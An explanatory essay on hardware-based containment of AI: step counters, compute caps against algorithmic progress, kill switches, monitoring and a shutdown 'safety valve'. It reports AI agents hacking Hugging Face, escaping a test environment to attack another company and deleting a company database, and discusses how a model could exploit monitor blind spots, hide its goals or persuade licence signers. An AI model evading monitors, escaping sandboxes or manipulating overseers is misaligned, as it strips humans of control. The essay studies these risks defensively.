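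The proof is correct but covers less than the paper's title suggests. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, points out in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers need to judge only the programs they build, not every possible one. Similarly, no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers could also design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which collects arguments that containment will fail, notes the same restriction.

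Judging a particular program can still be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of Turing machines (a very simple kind of computer) with only five internal states. In 1989 researchers found one that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. Decades later, about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled the last of them in 2024.

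### A counter needs no prediction

A circuit that stops every program after a fixed number of steps doesn't have to predict what the program will do. It works even if the program would never have stopped on its own. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because the limit concerns how long the machine runs, not what the program computes. The allowance in Petrie's off-switch is a counter of this kind. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues that every AI system should have a guaranteed stopping point.

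The counter has to cover the whole system. A server can cut off a language model after 1,000 tokens, but an agent program can call the model again, and the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a global counter. With a total limit of a million tokens, the agent stops after 1,000 full-length answers, however it arranges the calls.

The step limit also has to be low enough to stop an AI before it does serious harm. Melo and colleagues mention 2^80 steps as an example of a tractable limit. If each step is one arithmetic operation, 1,000 H100s would take about two weeks to reach it. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a limit that high could leave ample time for similar damage.

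They also describe a filter for systems that are sure to stop. A second program, the judge, checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. If the output should be a probability, the judge only has to check that it lies between 0 and 1. For a model that answers questions, the judge would have to determine whether each answer is harmless, and they acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Hardware can therefore ensure that a run ends, but not that it does no harm before then.

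Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that checking one finite system doesn't cover what it becomes if it rewrites itself. No algorithm can tell in advance, for every system, whether a safety property will still hold after the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting certificate of safety.

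This is a serious problem for certificates about behaviour, but much less of one for a counter in silicon, which the model can't rewrite. Hardware could also block each new version until someone has checked it. That would slow the system's development, and Gumbau Mezquita argues that every form of containment sacrifices some generality, speed or exactness.

### How better algorithms use up a limit

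A counter limits computation, but better algorithms do more with the same number of operations. How long such a limit stays useful depends on how fast algorithms improve.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the price of running a model to reach a given score on various tests had fallen five- to tenfold a year. Part of that fall came from competition and cheaper chips. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the study included only open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left a gain of roughly threefold a year.

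Suppose an authority slows a chip by 80 per cent, the largest cut in the Princeton throttling study. The chip then does a fifth of its former work, so algorithms have to become five times as efficient to make up the difference. If efficiency triples each year, that takes about a year and a half (3^1.5 = 5.2). A 99 per cent cut takes 4.2 years to offset, and each further tenfold cut adds only 2.1 years.

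Estimates for training vary much more. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay the same. Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is 10 times a year, including better data, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the most efficient way to match an existing level of ability improves.

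| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Time to offset a fivefold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training, with fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 3.4 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running a model | 3× | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI | Training, including better data | 10× | 8 months |
| MIRI | Training, to match an existing level | 60× | 5 months |

These figures measure different things and are based on limited data. Companies rarely publish how much computing they used, so some trend lines are drawn from only a few models. But even the lowest estimate implies that a fivefold cut would be offset within the working life of a chip.

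Even after that, a throttled chip remains five times slower than a full-speed chip running the same algorithms. This helps if defenders have the full-speed chips and are racing to fix security flaws before an attacker finds them. It helps much less if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to design a particular weapon.

### The case for hard caps

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argues for strict limits on AI computation in "How to not build AGI", a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes capping the total computation behind any AI model's output, including its training, at 10^27 operations, and the speed of computation at 10^20 operations per second. By his rough conversion, that speed corresponds to about 100,000 H100s. Unlike a limit on training alone, the two caps also cover a model that becomes more capable by thinking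 for longer.

His main argument is that operations are easy to count, while nobody can measure how dangerous a model is with much precision. Advanced chips are scarce, and a few companies make nearly all of them, so a government could enforce the caps without monitoring most computer users. The chips could enforce the caps by requiring licences that each cover a small amount of work.

Aguirre acknowledges that better algorithms may force the caps down or make them largely irrelevant. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a cap that holds capability constant would have to fall from 10^27 to about 4 × 10^24 operations in five years. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about ten months to reach the original cap, while about 400, which fit in 50 ordinary AI servers, could reach the lower one in the same time. A rule that at first applied only to a few giant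 data centres would then apply to universities and medium-sized companies, and violations would be much easier to hide.

The caps could still slow AI progress considerably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computing used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective computing grows about 15-fold a year. Once developers reach a cap, only the algorithms keep improving, so after two more years effective computing would have grown 9-fold instead of 225-fold.

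A cap might also slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. Epoch AI reports that the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most improvements work this way, developers need larger training runs to get the full benefit. But the experiments were tiny, and applying the result to the largest models requires extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

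AI could also speed up algorithmic progress by doing the research itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. In 49 per cent of simulations, progress still accelerated and sustained itself. This required both more efficient AI and AI that could take over more kinds of research task, since many copies of a weak researcher can't replace a brilliant one. The model leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, which a cap would restrict, so the 49 per cent is not an estimate of how often a cap would fail. Still, it shows that fixing the number of chips may not be enough to keep progress slow.

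### Deciding to stop

A cap applies automatically, but someone has to decide when to use an off-switch. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026) describes how companies are preparing for that decision. The strongest systems run across many computers, so unplugging one computer would not shut a system down.

OpenAI changed its procedures after its model hacked into Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. The staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing is a sensible default when they are unsure. OpenAI says the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company eventually wants to automate shutdowns for severe problems, which would be faster but would also turn some false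 alarms into outages.

All this depends on the monitor detecting the danger. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one 10 times. The monitor caught 8 attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Axios reports that the monitoring caught 50 per cent of malicious behaviour. If that figure comes from the same test, it must count every attack the monitor caught at least once. The average catch rate in a single trial would then be between 23 and 47 per cent.

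The monitor also tended to miss the same attacks each time. Half of the attacks escaped all ten trials, whereas only about one in 1,000 would have if the monitor had caught each attack half the time by chance. Running the same monitor again would therefore not help. A model capable enough to work out which attacks the monitor misses could use only those.

A more reliable switch does little to fix this. Suppose the monitor detects half of all dangerous behaviour, the people in charge act on 80 per cent of the alarms, and the chips respond to the switch 99 per cent of the time. The system then stops the danger in about 40 per cent of cases. Making the chips perfectly reliable barely changes that figure, but raising detection to 90 per cent increases it to about 71 per cent.

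People may also hesitate to use the switch. Suppose a shutdown would cost a company $10 million and the accident it fears would cost $1 billion. The company should stop the system once the chance of an accident passes 1 per cent. If customers come to rely on the system until a shutdown costs $200 million, that threshold rises to 20 per cent. A more capable system could also cause a larger accident, which would lower the threshold. But the company may give too little weight to an accident, because much of the harm may fall on other people.

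A regulator may sometimes have no central operator to give the order to, because nobody runs the whole network of machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. In one project, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Licensed chips would help, since a regulator could stop renewing their licences, but it would first have to find out which chips were taking part.

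### A safety valve that opens as capability rises

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes shutting an AI down without a human decision when its capability gets too high, much as a steam valve opens when the pressure gets too high. People usually worry that a capable AI will resist being switched off because it can't achieve its goals afterwards. Conitzer would therefore make being switched off its main goal and being helpful only its second choice.

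The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is deliberately weak and has a shutdown button just outside it. An AI too weak to escape the inner sandbox settles for being helpful. A more capable AI escapes it and presses the button before it can break through the outer sandbox.

Each dangerous ability needs its own exit, because an AI that is very good at persuasion may be poor at hacking. One exit could be a public website that shuts the AI down as soon as it manages to visit. Another could be a set of puzzles about what people are thinking. Solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person.

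Conitzer gives an informal proof that nobody would ever create a dangerous AI under this scheme, if four assumptions hold:

- **An exit comes before every danger.** For each dangerous combination of abilities, a weaker combination is already enough to leave the inner sandbox.
- **Progress is gradual.** Developers test an AI in the range between escape and danger, and finish testing it before they try a stronger one.
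- **The AI presses the button.** As soon as it can escape, it does so and shuts itself down.
- **People stop.** Developers then build nothing stronger.

Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at 100 on some scale and can leave the inner sandbox at 70. If the current model is at 60 and the next is 30 per cent more capable, it reaches 78, escapes the inner sandbox and shuts down. If the next model is twice as capable, it reaches 120, and developers get no warning before it becomes dangerous.

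Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and doubts each of them. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability. Training may not instil the intended goal, and an AI that has learned to complete every task might postpone its shutdown to finish its work. An AI might help other AIs to shut down so that they might do the same for it. After a shutdown, a company might just strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on. Society could come to depend on an AI that works well for years, then escapes and shuts down. If a published discovery made the escape possible, older models might shut down too.

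The proposal has the unusual advantage that greater capability makes shutdown easier. But it depends on training the AI to have the right goal, and hardware safeguards are attractive largely because they avoid this. The model that broke out of OpenAI's test environment went on to attack another company. An AI that gained the same ability under Conitzer's scheme would have to use it only to reach the button. Hardware could ensure that the button works, but not that the AI presses it. Conitzer presents the valve as an addition to other safeguards, to catch an AI that turns out more powerful than its developers expected.

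### Limits that hold against any intelligence

Some limits don't depend on the attacker's intelligence, and this is the best reply to the objection about scaling. No model can send a signal faster than light, find a valid proof of a false statement or work out a random password from information that doesn't contain it. Other limits weaken. A signature scheme can fail when someone finds better mathematics, as the weaknesses that AI found in 2026 show, and a cap that limits leaks to a fixed share of traffic lets more data out as traffic grows.

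A circuit also works without the model's cooperation. An AI that hides its goals from its trainers still stops when a counter in the chip reaches zero, provided it can't alter the circuit or get another licence. More capable models may be better at getting licences, either by persuading the person who signs them or by seeming harmless. Requiring several signatures makes persuasion harder, but it doesn't help if every signer sees the same misleading evidence.

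Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before a chip is made, but attackers can keep searching with newer models afterwards, which gives them the advantage in the long run. Suppose a design contains 20 flaws and the best model available finds 19 of them. The engineers fix those and send the design to the factory. Three years later, a better model finds the last flaw, and by then nobody can change the circuit.

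A proof doesn't have this weakness. Once AI has proved that a licence checker's design follows its rule, even a much smarter model can't find an input that makes the design break that rule. The attacker would have to look for a mistake in the proof's assumptions.
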